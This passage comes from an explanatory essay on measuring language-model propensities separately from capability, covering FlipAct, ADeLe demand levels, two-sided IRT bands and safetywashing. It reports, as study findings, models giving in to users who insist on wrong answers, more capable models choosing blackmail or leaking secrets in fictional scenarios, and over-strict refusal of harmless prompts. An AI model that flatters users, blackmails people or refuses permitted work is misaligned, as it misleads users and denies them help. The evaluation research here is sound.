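*Sensitivity or Criterion?*, by Dong, Hu and colleagues, introduces FlipAct, a test that matches knowledge much more strictly. It covers when to act rather than when to refuse. Each question describes a physical situation, such as a very dry room, and a person who uses a tool to bring it back to normal. The model must answer Yes or No to whether using the tool is wise.

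Many of the questions come in groups of four, which combine two tools with two situations:

| | Humidifier (adds 2 steps of moisture) | Industrial dehumidifier (removes 3 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Very dry room | Yes, +2 | No, −3 |
| Dangerously wet room | No, −2 | Yes, +3 |

Answering correctly for either room requires knowing what the two tools do and what the room needs. Learning what a humidifier is for should help a model with both the Yes and the No. A model that has learned this but ignores the state of the room will give the same answer for both rooms and get one wrong.

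The numbers in the table are evidence scores, which measure how much closer to normal the tool brings the room. Let v be the room's distance from normal, which is −2 for very dry and +3 for dangerously wet. Let δ be the tool's direction, +1 if it adds moisture and −1 if it removes it, and let μ be its strength, from 1 to 3. The tool moves the room from v to v + δμ, so the evidence score is

ΔU = |v| − |v + δμ|

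For the humidifier in the very dry room, ΔU is |−2| − |−2 + 2| = 2. In the dangerously wet room, ΔU is |3| − |3 + 2| = −2. The correct answer is Yes when ΔU is above zero. Some tools overshoot, like an ice bath that cools a slightly hot person until they are slightly cold. The person is then as far from normal as before, so ΔU is 0 and the answer is No.

Dong and colleagues used language models to rate each tool's direction and strength, but the rule alone determined the correct answers. The main set has 1,880 questions about temperature, light, moisture and three other physical properties. The correct answer is Yes for half of them and No for the rest.

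For each model, they then fitted a curve to the probability of answering Yes:

P(Yes) = σ(a(ΔU − τ))

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = ½. The slope a measures sensitivity, because a steep curve means the model's answers depend strongly on the evidence. The criterion τ is the evidence score at which the model is equally likely to answer Yes or No. A positive τ means the model answers Yes less often than the rule warrants. The slope and criterion correspond to d′ and c, except that the rule fixes the zero point of τ for every model, while the zero point of c depends on each test's mix of questions.

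For example, Qwen3-32B had an a of 0.58 and a τ of 0.14, and the later Qwen3.5-27B had an a of 0.57 and a τ of 2.68. By the formula, the older model would approve a tool with a score of +2 about 75% of the time and one with a score of −2 about 22% of the time. For the newer model, the rates would be about 40% and 6%. The nearly equal values of a suggest that the newer model separates good uses from bad ones as well as the older one does but says Yes less readily. Accuracy alone, which was 69% for the older model and 62% for the newer one, could make the newer model seem to understand tools less well.

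### What FlipAct found in 44 models

Dong and colleagues tested 44 open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters. Sensitivity (a) behaved as we'd expect of a capability. Within the Qwen3 family, it rose from 0.34 in the 4-billion-parameter model to 0.58 in the 32-billion-parameter one, although in Qwen3.5 it peaked at 9 billion. Across 18 models, it also correlated with d′ on three of four other tests of when to act, at 0.67 to 0.70, but the correlation on the fourth was 0.02.

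The criterion did not depend on size when Dong and colleagues pooled all the models. Of the 21 models whose τ they could determine well, 18 had a positive one. Within families, τ moved towards zero as models grew, but this is partly a consequence of how it is defined. It follows c/d′ almost exactly:

τ ≈ −0.09 + 3.22 × c/d′

If c stays at 0.5 and sensitivity (d′) doubles from 0.6 to 1.2, τ falls from about 2.6 to 1.25. Like c, τ therefore has to be interpreted together with d′.

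This matters for two releases of Mistral-Small-24B from January and June 2025. They are the same size, but τ was +2.18 for the first and −1.10 for the second. Both had an a of at least 0.30, which Dong and colleagues required for their comparison with other tests, but that doesn't make their sensitivities equal. Their accuracy and their rates of correct No answers allow a closer comparison. Because half of the questions have the answer Yes, these figures imply the following rates:

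| Release | Says Yes when it should | Says Yes when it shouldn't | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 44% | 22% | 61% | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| June 2025 | 76% | 48% | 64% | 0.76 | −0.33 |

The criterion c fell by 0.79, while d′ rose by only 0.14, which could be chance on 1,880 questions. Most of the change was therefore in the criterion, though sensitivity may also have improved slightly. Accuracy alone would have shown a three-point gain, but not that the newer release approved more than twice as many bad uses of tools.

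### Can training move the criterion alone?

Much may have changed between the two Mistral releases, so comparing them can't show which kind of training moves the criterion. To find out, Dong and colleagues trained four models in two different ways.

They first made each model more likely to say Yes without changing its weights. As in the experiments on refusal directions, they found the direction in the model's activations that separated its Yes answers from its No answers, and strengthened that direction while the model ran. Then they trained the original model to match the steered model's answers on 940 questions, and tested the trained model on the other 940. In a separate experiment, they trained the original models on the correct answers.

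| Model | Before: a, τ | After copying the steered model: a, τ | After training on correct answers: a, τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47, +2.33 | 0.55, −2.11 | 1.09, −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75, +1.88 | 0.73, +0.86 | 1.22, +0.18 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.36, +2.17 | 0.35, +0.30 | 1.56, −0.41 |
| Mistral-Small-24B (January) | 0.59, +3.47 | 0.42, +0.19 | 1.16, +0.08 |

Copying the steered model lowered τ in all four models, though the change in Gemma was just short of statistical significance. None of the changes in the slope a was significant. For Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma, a further test ruled out slope changes larger than 0.12. The test was inconclusive for the other two models, and Mistral's slope may really have fallen.

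Dong and colleagues chose how strongly to steer each model by looking for the largest change in τ that left sensitivity nearly intact. Their experiment therefore shows that training can shift the criterion with little change in sensitivity, but not that ordinary updates usually do so. Training on correct answers increased sensitivity, raised accuracy by 17 to 24 percentage points and brought τ close to zero, so a large shift in τ after an update can accompany a real gain in skill. The gain in sensitivity did not carry over to other tests.

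### A habit of answering No

A model may answer No because it judges the tool unsuitable, or because it tends to answer No whatever the question. To separate these two causes, Dong and colleagues also asked reversed questions, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where No means the person should use the tool.

If τ_d is the model's threshold for the evidence and b is its preference for the word No, the ordinary wording measures τ_d + b and the reversed wording measures τ_d − b. The average of the two is τ_d, and half their difference is b. For Qwen3.5-27B, τ_d was −0.17 and b was 3.24, so its apparent caution came almost entirely from its preference for the word No. It was no more cautious about the evidence than Qwen3-32B, whose τ_d was 0.63.

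The January release of Mistral-Small-24B stayed cautious under the reversed wordings. Dong and colleagues did not try these on the June release, so its τ of −1.10 may partly reflect a preference for Yes. When2Call avoids this problem because the model chooses between calling a tool and three other replies, none of which is Yes. On that test, c fell from −0.04 in January to −0.33 in June, so the June release does seem readier to act.

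In the training experiment, most of the shift was a preference for the word Yes. After Qwen3-8B was trained to copy its steered version, it approved 30 percentage points more of the tool uses under the ordinary wording but 11 points fewer under the reversed wording. Some readiness to act carried over to the two tests without Yes or No answers, where c fell by 0.04 to 0.21.

The exact value of τ is also less reliable than its sign. The models' answers depended mostly on whether a tool helped, not on how much. The median model said Yes to 13–17% of the tools that made things worse and to 43–52% of those that helped, with no steady rise within either group. It also approved 40% of the tools that overshot, although the rule counts those approvals as wrong. In 9 of the 21 models, the rate of Yes answers never reached one half, so τ lies on a part of the fitted curve that the data don't reach.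 In a second run with the ordinary wording, the January Mistral release had a τ of +3.33 instead of +2.18.

τ is also not a general measure of caution. Across models, it had almost no correlation with c on two of the four other tests and a weak correlation, 0.19, on a third. The correlation of 0.51 on the fourth depended on three models. FlipAct's questions all use one template about physical objects, and none involves help with anything harmful, so its τ doesn't measure how readily a model refuses. Changes in τ may be more informative than its level. When Dong and colleagues lowered τ by training, c moved in the same direction in all 23 combinations of model and outside test that they could score.

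### Matching by demand level

FlipAct can match questions so closely because a simple rule determines every answer. Most tasks, from medical advice to programming, have no such rule, but a tester can still compare versions on tasks of similar difficulty. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels".

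They wrote scoring guides for 18 kinds of demand. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning, and five are areas of knowledge. The last two are how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. A language model rates each question on every kind of demand, from 0 for none to 5 or more. For example, one classic puzzle is to say where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. This puzzle may rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning. The collection has 16,108 rated questions from 20 existing benchmarks.

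A tester can then plot a model's success rate against each kind of demand and read off its ability from the level at which it starts to fail. The levels come from the scoring guides, so they stay the same when new models arrive, whereas a scale based on how many models fail each question would shift with every generation.

Differences in how much tests demand can also explain disputes about what models can do. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, researchers reached opposite conclusions about whether AI can reason because their tests demanded very different levels of the same abilities.

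A common way to make a test harder is to put more work into each question, and the rating for the amount of work records this. Suppose a question contains ten simple sums and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If an update raises a model's accuracy on each sum from 95% to 99%, its success rate on the whole question rises from about 60% to 90%. The model has become only a little more reliable at simple sums, but the higher score could be mistaken for a large gain in mathematical ability.

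The earlier example of the insistent user shows how demand levels help with propensities. Suppose the tester has 300 mathematics problems, 100 at each of three levels of quantitative reasoning, and keeps the other demands low. Each version of the model first attempts the problems without pressure, then attempts them again in new conversations where the user insists on a wrong answer.

| Level | Old version solves | New version solves | Old version gives in | New version gives in |
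|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99% | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 50% | 95% | 46% | 23% |
| 5 | 5% | 10% | 79% | 77% |
| All | 51% | 68% | 45% | 40% |

The new version gives in less often overall, but only because it can solve many more of the level 3 problems and so has its own answer to defend. At level 1, where both versions can solve nearly every problem, it gives in twice as often as the old one. A developer who looked only at the total might mistakenly announce that the new version stands up to users better.

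Matching the questions on difficulty would not have been enough to reveal this, because both versions get the same level 3 problems and the results are still misleading. The tester has to find levels where the two versions also succeed about equally often without pressure. Level 1 works because its questions are so easy that ability doesn't matter. At level 3, the tester could keep only the problems that both versions solve without pressure.

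Dividing the questions into levels makes each comparison less precise. With 100 problems, a gap as large as 10% versus 20% would arise by chance about one time in twenty even if the versions were equally likely to give in.

The levels also have to cover every demand that could cause a failure. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 that faces a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because the second demand exceeds its ability, even though it can meet the other three. Similarly, a problem that needs simple arithmetic and specialist knowledge of chemistry would not belong with the easy ones.

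The pressure itself might make a problem harder, for example if the user's argument contains a subtle error that the model has to find. The tester can check this by rating each problem's difficulty with and without the user's message. The same language model should do all the ratings, since a change of rater could be mistaken for a change in difficulty.

*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a LessWrong analysis that uses ADeLe to follow successive models, notes that none of the questions rates above 5, which makes estimates for the strongest models less reliable. The questions are also text only and involve no tools. To compare two versions of an agent that browses the web or writes software, a tester would first have to rate the demands of those tasks.

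## Can a propensity be measured on a scale of its own?

Exam boards often need to compare candidates who answered different questions. They use item response theory, a method from psychology that puts candidates and questions on a single scale. Each candidate has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty b, and the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

σ is the same function as in FlipAct's curve, so the probability is one half when ability equals difficulty. If a is 1, the probability rises to 73% when a candidate's ability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% when it is two units above. A larger a makes the rise steeper.

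After an update, a scale like this for propensities would let a tester report, for instance, that a model's risk aversion had moved from 0.2 to 1.1, however its skills had changed.

Some researchers have applied the formula unchanged to safety, counting a safe response as a correct answer. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted it to six safety benchmarks and called the resulting θ a model's "latent safety ability". On one set of hostile prompts, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, yet their θ values ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The scale could therefore rank models whose raw scores were nearly the same.

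This formula always rewards a higher θ. That is right for abilities, since being better at arithmetic doesn't make someone more likely to get a sum wrong. But a model that refused every request would also get the top score on a test made only of hostile prompts. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted the formula to eight benchmarks separately and compared the results for 134 models. The values of θ from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test refusal of harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated negatively, at −0.67 to −0.77, with θ on OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts, where the right response is to answer. The paper calls the common factor refusal strictness. The formula can't express that a model can be too strict as well as too lax.

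### An acceptable band

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues solve this by giving each item a lower and an upper limit on propensity, written [b_l, b_u], instead of one difficulty. In one of their examples, a model that prefers red to blue has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the model can have a much stronger preference for red and still choose correctly, so the second item has a wider band of acceptable propensities.

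The probability of success is a product of two curves:

P(success) = A × σ(a′(θ − b_l)) × σ(a′(b_u − θ))

The first curve falls when the model has too little of the propensity, and the second falls when it has too much. The values A and a′ correct a flaw in the plain product. Without them, and with a = 1, a model exactly in the middle of the band [−2, 2] would succeed only 78% of the time. In the middle of the narrower band [−0.5, 0.5], it would succeed only 39% of the time, even though it has exactly the propensity that the question calls for. If r is half the width of the band, the corrections are

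a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1

A = 1 / σ(a′r)²

The first makes the curves steeper for narrow bands, and the second raises the peak to exactly 1. For the band [−2, 2] with a = 1, r is 2, a′ is about 1.65 and A is about 1.075, which gives these results:

| θ | First curve | Second curve | P(success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.964 | 0.964 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.839 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.161 | 0.17 |

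The probabilities for negative values of θ mirror those for positive values. When a is 1, the probability at either limit of a band is always between 0.50 and 0.57, so each limit means nearly the same as a difficulty in the original formula.

The original formula is a special case of the new one, in which a capability is a trait that a model can't have too much of. As the upper limit b_u goes to infinity, r grows without bound, so e^(1/r) approaches 1 and a′ approaches a. A and the second curve both approach 1, which leaves σ(a(θ − b_l)), the formula for an ability with the lower limit as the difficulty.

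To place a model on the scale, a tester finds the θ that makes the model's pattern of successes and failures most probable. For example, a model that passes the items whose bands extend to 2 and fails those whose bands stop at 0 gets a θ of about 1.

### Twelve models and seven prompts

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried the method on four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, preferring company to solitude, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one doesn't know about. They wrote a set of easy multiple-choice questions for each. (Each set has about 250 questions according to the main text, but 348 to 359 according to the appendix.) In one question, a researcher can apply for a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400, or a 75.2% chance of $515, and the first option is clearly the best.

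GPT-4.1 set the band for each question using written descriptions of seven levels from −3 to +3. It gave the funding question a band of [−1, 3]. By this rating, even an extremely cautious model would choose the guaranteed $500, and only a model with a strong taste for risk would gamble.

They then used system prompts to push twelve models to each of the seven levels and measured θ each time. This is like checking a thermometer in water of known temperature. The correlation r between the prompted and measured levels was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. These three combinations show what different values of r can mean:

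| Prompted level | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, avoiding risk | −2.13 | −1.90 | −0.04 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 2.09 | 2.22 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ultracrepidarianism | −1.64 | −1.56 | −0.81 | −0.61 | −0.58 | −0.21 | −0.18 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, avoiding risk | −1.35 | 3.64 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.05 | 1.40 | 3.63 | 0.41 |

Llama 3.3 scored fairly close to the level in its prompt. Llama 3.2 has almost as high a correlation, but it stayed on the cautious side of zero even when the prompt told it to pronounce on everything. A high correlation shows that the readings rise with the prompted levels, but not that a reading of 2 matches the description of level 2. The Qwen model was told to have a strong preference for risk, but it scored as extremely risk-averse.

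Most of the exceptions concerned sociability, where only four of the twelve models reached 0.9. NVIDIA's Nemotron reached only 0.12, and when prompted for extreme solitude it measured 2.74, near the sociable end. For ultracrepidarianism, one prompt gave OpenAI's o1 a θ of −13.68 with a standard error of 393. We'd expect this if o1 failed every question, because any θ far enough outside the bands would then fit its answers equally well.

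The prompts also make this test easier than it looks. The prompt for level +2 of risk aversion instructed models to take the safe option unless the risky one had a massive advantage, such as more than twice the expected value. A model that follows instructions well can apply this rule without a settled attitude to risk. The correlations therefore partly measure instruction following, which is a capability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues acknowledge that Llama 3.2 may have been unable to follow its prompts rather than resistant to them.

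### Do the bands help to predict failures?

A useful scale should help predict what a model will do on tasks not designed to test the propensity. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used six existing benchmarks, including the SAT and LSAT entrance exams, to train a statistical predictor of which questions each of twelve models would get right. One version of the predictor used only each question's ADeLe demand levels, while the other also used the question's bands for sociability, risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism.

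They scored the predictors by AUROC. If we pick at random one question that the model answered correctly and one that it got wrong, AUROC is the probability that the predictor gave the first a better chance of success. Tossing a coin would score 0.5, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

On a benchmark left out of the predictor's training data, the bands raised AUROC by 0.019 on average. Ten of the twelve models showed a gain, and chance alone would rarely produce such a consistent result (p = 0.0068). On new questions from benchmarks in the training data, the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38).

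A gain of 0.019 means the predictor put about two more pairs in every hundred in the right order. This is a small improvement on ordinary exam questions, where a model's attitude to risk or company has little chance to matter. The gain was about as small on a set of 360 questions where ultracrepidarianism should matter a great deal, because the accompanying text lacked the answers to half of them. Adding the ultracrepidarianism bands there raised the average AUROC by 0.016 to 0.019, depending on how the models were prompted.

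Both limits of the band seem to carry information. When Romero-Alvarado and colleagues replaced each band with its midpoint, AUROC on the unseen benchmarks fell by 0.007 to 0.008, although for one of the three ways of rounding the midpoint, the drop could be due to chance. A question can have a midpoint of 0 because it requires perfect neutrality or because the propensity makes no difference, and the midpoint alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

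These experiments tested the bands more than θ, because the predictor learned how each model's success varied with the bands but never received the model's θ, its measured position on the scale. It has not yet been shown that a θ measured on the easy questions predicts how the same model will behave on a new benchmark.

### Extending the method to 28 propensities

In October 2026, a team that includes Romero-Alvarado published *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), which covers 28 propensities, among them need for power, agreeableness, altruism and hedonism. It describes the levels of each propensity and provides 8,376 questions in total. For example, a decision-maker at −1 on cooperativeness gives up small gains in efficiency to avoid working with others. At −2, it cooperates only to avert a disaster, and at −3 it would rather accept the disaster.

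GPT-4o wrote the questions, each with an intended band, and GPT-5.1 then rated them without seeing those bands. The two bands matched exactly for only 30.5% of the questions, but both limits were within one level for 83.2%. The agreement depended heavily on the intended band:

| Intended bands | Exact match | Both limits within one level |
|---|---|---|
| [−3, 0] and [0, 3] | 8.8% and 7.7% | 71.8% and 62.5% |
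| [−3, 1] and [−1, 3] | 33.4% and 21.0% | 89.8% and 82.7% |
| [−3, 2] and [−2, 3] | 52.5% and 59.7% | 96.5% and 96.0% |

One level is a large difference on a seven-level scale. Agreement was worst on bands that end at 0, which should separate a neutral model from a mildly biased one. GPT-5.1 tended to extend these bands past 0. If a question's true band is [−3, 0] but GPT-5.1 rates it [−3, 1], a model with a true θ of 0.5 will probably fail it, and the tester will conclude that the model's θ is above 1.

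Part of the disagreement may come from the descriptions. The one for cooperativeness introduces the tasks at level −2 as ones that a decision-maker will fail if its bias reaches −2, then adds that a decision-maker with that bias would still solve them. (Cooperativeness nevertheless had the most exact matches among the larger question sets, at 62.1%. Psychopathy had the fewest, at 6.2%.)

Even perfect agreement would show only that two language models from the same company read the descriptions the same way. Romero and colleagues say that there is no ground truth for the bands, and they did not use the questions to measure any AI system.

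It is also unclear whether propensities from research on humans exist in the same form in AI models. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compared answers to a 300-item personality questionnaire from 56 models and about 21,000 people. The people differed mainly in their traits, while the models differed mainly in response bias, such as a habit of choosing high numbers whether a statement described the trait or its opposite. Five models gave the same number every time. The new questions ask for a choice between actions, so a habit of agreeing can't affect the answers, but a habit of choosing the first option could unless the tester shuffles the options.

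### Does the scale measure a cause?

Voudouris and colleagues have a more basic objection to how AI researchers mostly use item response theory. Researchers usually estimate abilities and difficulties together from one table of right and wrong answers. A question then counts as hard because many models failed it, and a model counts as able because it passed questions that others failed. This is circular and doesn't explain what makes a question hard. Two questions could have the same difficulty for different reasons, and researchers wouldn't know how to write another question of that difficulty.

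The estimates can also shift whenever new models join the table, although a model's abilities can't depend on who else sat the exam.

Voudouris and colleagues blame this use of the formula rather than the formula itself. In research on human memory, for instance, theory predicts which lists will be harder to recall before anyone tries to recall them. In the study that found refusal strictness, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (including Voudouris) warn that their factor names summarise patterns in the data and may not correspond to validated traits.

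Bands based on written descriptions avoid both the circularity and the shifting estimates, as ADeLe's demand levels do. GPT-4.1 set the bands from each question's text, without using any model's answers. The descriptions also give the scale a meaningful zero, where a model decides purely on the merits of the task. A scale that researchers fit only to responses has no natural zero or unit, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, so they must choose both by convention.

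The unit is still questionable, because the formula treats the steps between levels as equal. The levels have names like "mild", "strong" and "extreme", and the step from neutral to mild may not be as large as the step from strong to extreme. An update that moves θ from 0 to 0.5 may therefore be a larger or smaller change in propensity than one that moves it from 2 to 2.5.

Voudouris and colleagues recommend identifying causes by varying a feature of the situation while keeping the system fixed. The bands only partly do this. The questions differ in how serious the consequences of a bias would be, but also in setting, wording and length, any of which might explain why a model fails some of them. The seven prompts don't settle this either, because a new system prompt changes the system rather than the situation.

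A more direct test would raise the amount in the blue pot from $101 to $200 in small steps and keep everything else the same. If the bands are right, a model with a mild preference for red should start choosing blue at about the amount where the band first includes the model's θ. A series like this for each propensity would also show whether the steps between levels are equal.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, raise another problem that applies to every version of the formula. Item response theory treats unexpected answers as random noise, which is reasonable for people, but an AI model's answers can shift systematically with the phrasing of a question, the sampling settings or the earlier conversation. If an update changes how a model reacts to a phrase that appears in most of the questions, the model's θ may change even though its propensity has not.

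### Placing two versions on the scale

To compare two versions of a model, a tester would give both the same questions with the same bands, and either the same system prompt or none, then estimate θ for each version and compare the difference with its standard error. Asking each question several times would help separate real changes from chance. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) asked every question ten times to compare Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, though only on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

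The published results for GPT-4o and o1 show how the calculation would go, although o1 is a different kind of model and not an update of GPT-4o. Without a system prompt, GPT-4o had a θ of −0.55 for ultracrepidarianism, with a standard error of 0.04, and o1 had a θ of 0.24, with a standard error of 0.09. The difference is 0.79 and its standard error is √(0.04² + 0.09²), or about 0.10, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. With a = 1, the formula predicts these rates of success:

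| Band of the question | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| [−3, 0] | 82% | 43% |
| [−3, 2] | over 99% | 97% |

Almost all the evidence that the two models differ comes from questions with a limit close to their positions. For models near neutral, these are questions with a limit at 0, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 agreed least on questions of this kind in the larger collection.

The standard errors leave out some of the uncertainty, because they are calculated on the assumption that the bands are correct and the formula fits. For risk aversion, the measure of fit was slightly below zero for both GPT-4o and o1, which normally means that the formula explained the answers no better than a constant success rate would. Yet both models had a θ of −1.34 with a standard error of only 0.02, which on its own would suggest a very precise measurement.

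A change in capability can also move θ, because the formula doesn't allow for careless mistakes. When θ is in the middle of a question's band, the formula gives a probability of exactly 1 for a correct answer. One mistake on a question with the band [−2, 2] therefore rules out a θ of 0, however many other questions the model gets right. Values close to 0 also become very unlikely, since such a mistake is about 18 times as probable at θ = 1 as at θ = 0.25. If the old version of a neutral model makes a few careless mistakes and the new version makes none, the update may appear to have removed a bias even though the old version had none.

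Psychologists address this problem in other models of testing. Jo and Wilson describe one that includes a slip probability, the chance that someone fails a question despite having the skills for it. A similar term in the two-sided formula would cap the probability of success at, say, 98%, so that a single mistake would no longer rule out any value of θ.

The tester can also check for mistakes directly. In the funding question, no attitude to risk would justify taking a guaranteed $400 over a guaranteed $500, so a version that takes the $400 has probably misread the question. For the pots of money, she can make both pots the same colour and keep only the questions that both versions then answer correctly. Any remaining difference between the versions is more likely to come from their preferences.

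Nobody seems to have published two-sided measurements of this kind for successive versions of a model. The closest work concerns models that grade essays, which can be too harsh or too lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of versions, including Claude Sonnet 4 with 4.5 and 4.5 with 4.6, and found that severity shifted in all five, though not always in the same direction. A standard measure of agreement between two sets of grades also changed in four of the pairs, so the quality of the grading may have changed too.

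Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a change that no developer had labelled as an update. They sent the same TruthfulQA questions to one commercial service twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The scored results differed on 33.6% of the questions, while the researchers would have expected about 2.0% from ordinary variation. Something in the service had changed, but the number of differing results can't show whether it was the model's knowledge, its readiness to guess or the software around it.

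## Can capability be adjusted for statistically, and should it be?

Matched questions and two-sided scales require new tests. Most published safety scores come from older tests without these safeguards, so a tester may want to correct the scores for capability. She then needs a measure of general capability and an estimate of how each safety score usually changes with it.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made such estimates for many common safety tests. They worried that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing.

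### One capability score from many tests

The study combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into one score per model. It rescaled every test to the same average and spread, then took a weighted sum. The weights came from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that differs most between models. A test gets a large weight if models that do well on it also do well on the others.

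The first principal component, a weighted sum of the 12 test scores, captured 70.8% of the variation in them. On this component, Llama 3 70B scored 4.58, Llama 3 8B scored 1.10 and Llama 2 7B scored −1.86.

A single number can summarize results on many tests because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. In *benchmark correlations*, a chart by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the median rank correlation among 17 capability tests is 0.73. However, principal component analysis produces a first component from any table of scores, even if no common ability explains them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) makes the related criticism that the method offers no model of the scores that the data could contradict.

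Ren and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation of each safety score with the capability score and with training compute. On all the tests below, a higher score means a safer model.

| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
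| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting reworded harmful requests | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not falling back on stereotypes | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

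For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA also measure capability. With only 26 models, the figure for ambiguous BBQ is hard to distinguish from chance.

A small difference in design can change how strongly a benchmark correlates with capability, as BBQ shows. Its questions describe two people and ask, for example, which of them committed a crime. In the ambiguous version, the passage doesn't reveal the answer, so the model should say that it can't tell. In the other version, the passage does reveal the answer, and the correlation with capability is 76.8% because the test mostly measures reading comprehension. Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind nevertheless reported this version as a safety measure.

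They treat correlations below 40% as low, including negative ones. That makes sense if the worry is safetywashing, since nobody can advertise a capability gain as a safety gain if it lowers the safety score. But for a comparison of two versions, a correlation of −66.8% is as much of a problem as one of +66.8%. If the relation held, a more capable version would tend to look more sycophantic even if its developer had changed nothing else.

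A tester can use the relation between capability and test scores across models to adjust the result of an update. Suppose that, across many models, each extra point of capability goes with 4 extra percentage points on a truthfulness test. An update raises a model's capability from 1 to 4 and its truthfulness from 50% to 60%. The capability gain alone predicts a rise of 12 percentage points, so the adjusted change is −2. The new version is more truthful than the old one, but slightly less truthful than its capability gain would predict.

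### Do the correlations hold for newer models?

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) is close to a repetition, but with different tests. It measured capability as the average of two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, on models released in 2024 and 2025. Among 21 models, the more capable ones were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios (the correlation between capability and avoiding these acts was −0.44). Capability had almost no correlation with resisting jailbreaks (0.08).

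When Wang and colleagues added more models, the first correlation weakened to −0.16 on 40 models and the second rose to 0.34 on 41, although either change could be due to chance. Among models from the same developer, the correlations averaged −0.14 and 0.26. In PropensityBench, Sehwag and colleagues found a similarly weak correlation of about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of the models.

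For sycophancy, the correlation with capability seems to have reversed. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) tested 60 models in scripted conversations where a user keeps pushing over four turns, for example by insisting that 5 × 9 is 54 or begging for a false doctor's note. The more capable models gave in less often, with a correlation of −0.64. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) measured how much more often models agree when a question ends with a confident "right?". In six model families, newer releases were swayed less (a correlation of −0.50), although part of the older models' agreement came from a general tendency to answer yes.

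The reversal may come from differences between these tests and the one in *Safetywashing*, rather than from a change in the models. Developers may also have trained against sycophancy since then. Either way, the old relation would be a poor basis for adjusting a new result. A tester who used it would expect a more capable version to be more sycophantic, and would credit the developer for doing better than a trend that may no longer exist.

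Adjusting for capability can still be informative. After Wang and colleagues did so, models that did less harm on *AgentHarm* also resisted jailbreaks better, with a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so this suggests that they detect a shared propensity that knowledge doesn't explain. That propensity doesn't extend to safety in general. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reanalysed the *Safetywashing* data and found that, apart from the three jailbreak tests, many of the tests least related to capability also had little relation to each other.

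### Measures with the control built in

Some measures need less adjustment because their formulas already remove much of the effect of capability. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model is 70% confident in each of 100 answers, about 70 of them will be right.

The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the average squared difference between the model's confidence in each answer and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Another measure, the calibration error, groups answers by confidence and compares the confidence in each group with the share of right answers.

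On MMLU, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy across the chat models, while the calibration error had one of only 20.1%. (Ren and colleagues reversed both measures so that higher meant better.) The Brier score is therefore almost a measure of accuracy when we use it to compare models. To see why, let c be the model's confidence and a(c) the share of answers that are right at that confidence. The Brier score is then the sum of two parts:

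Brier score = average of (a(c) − c)² + average of a(c)(1 − a(c))

The first part is the square of the calibration error. The second, called refinement, doesn't depend on whether the stated confidence is correct. It shrinks towards zero as a model gets nearly everything right. Here is what can happen when an update makes a model both more accurate and more overconfident:

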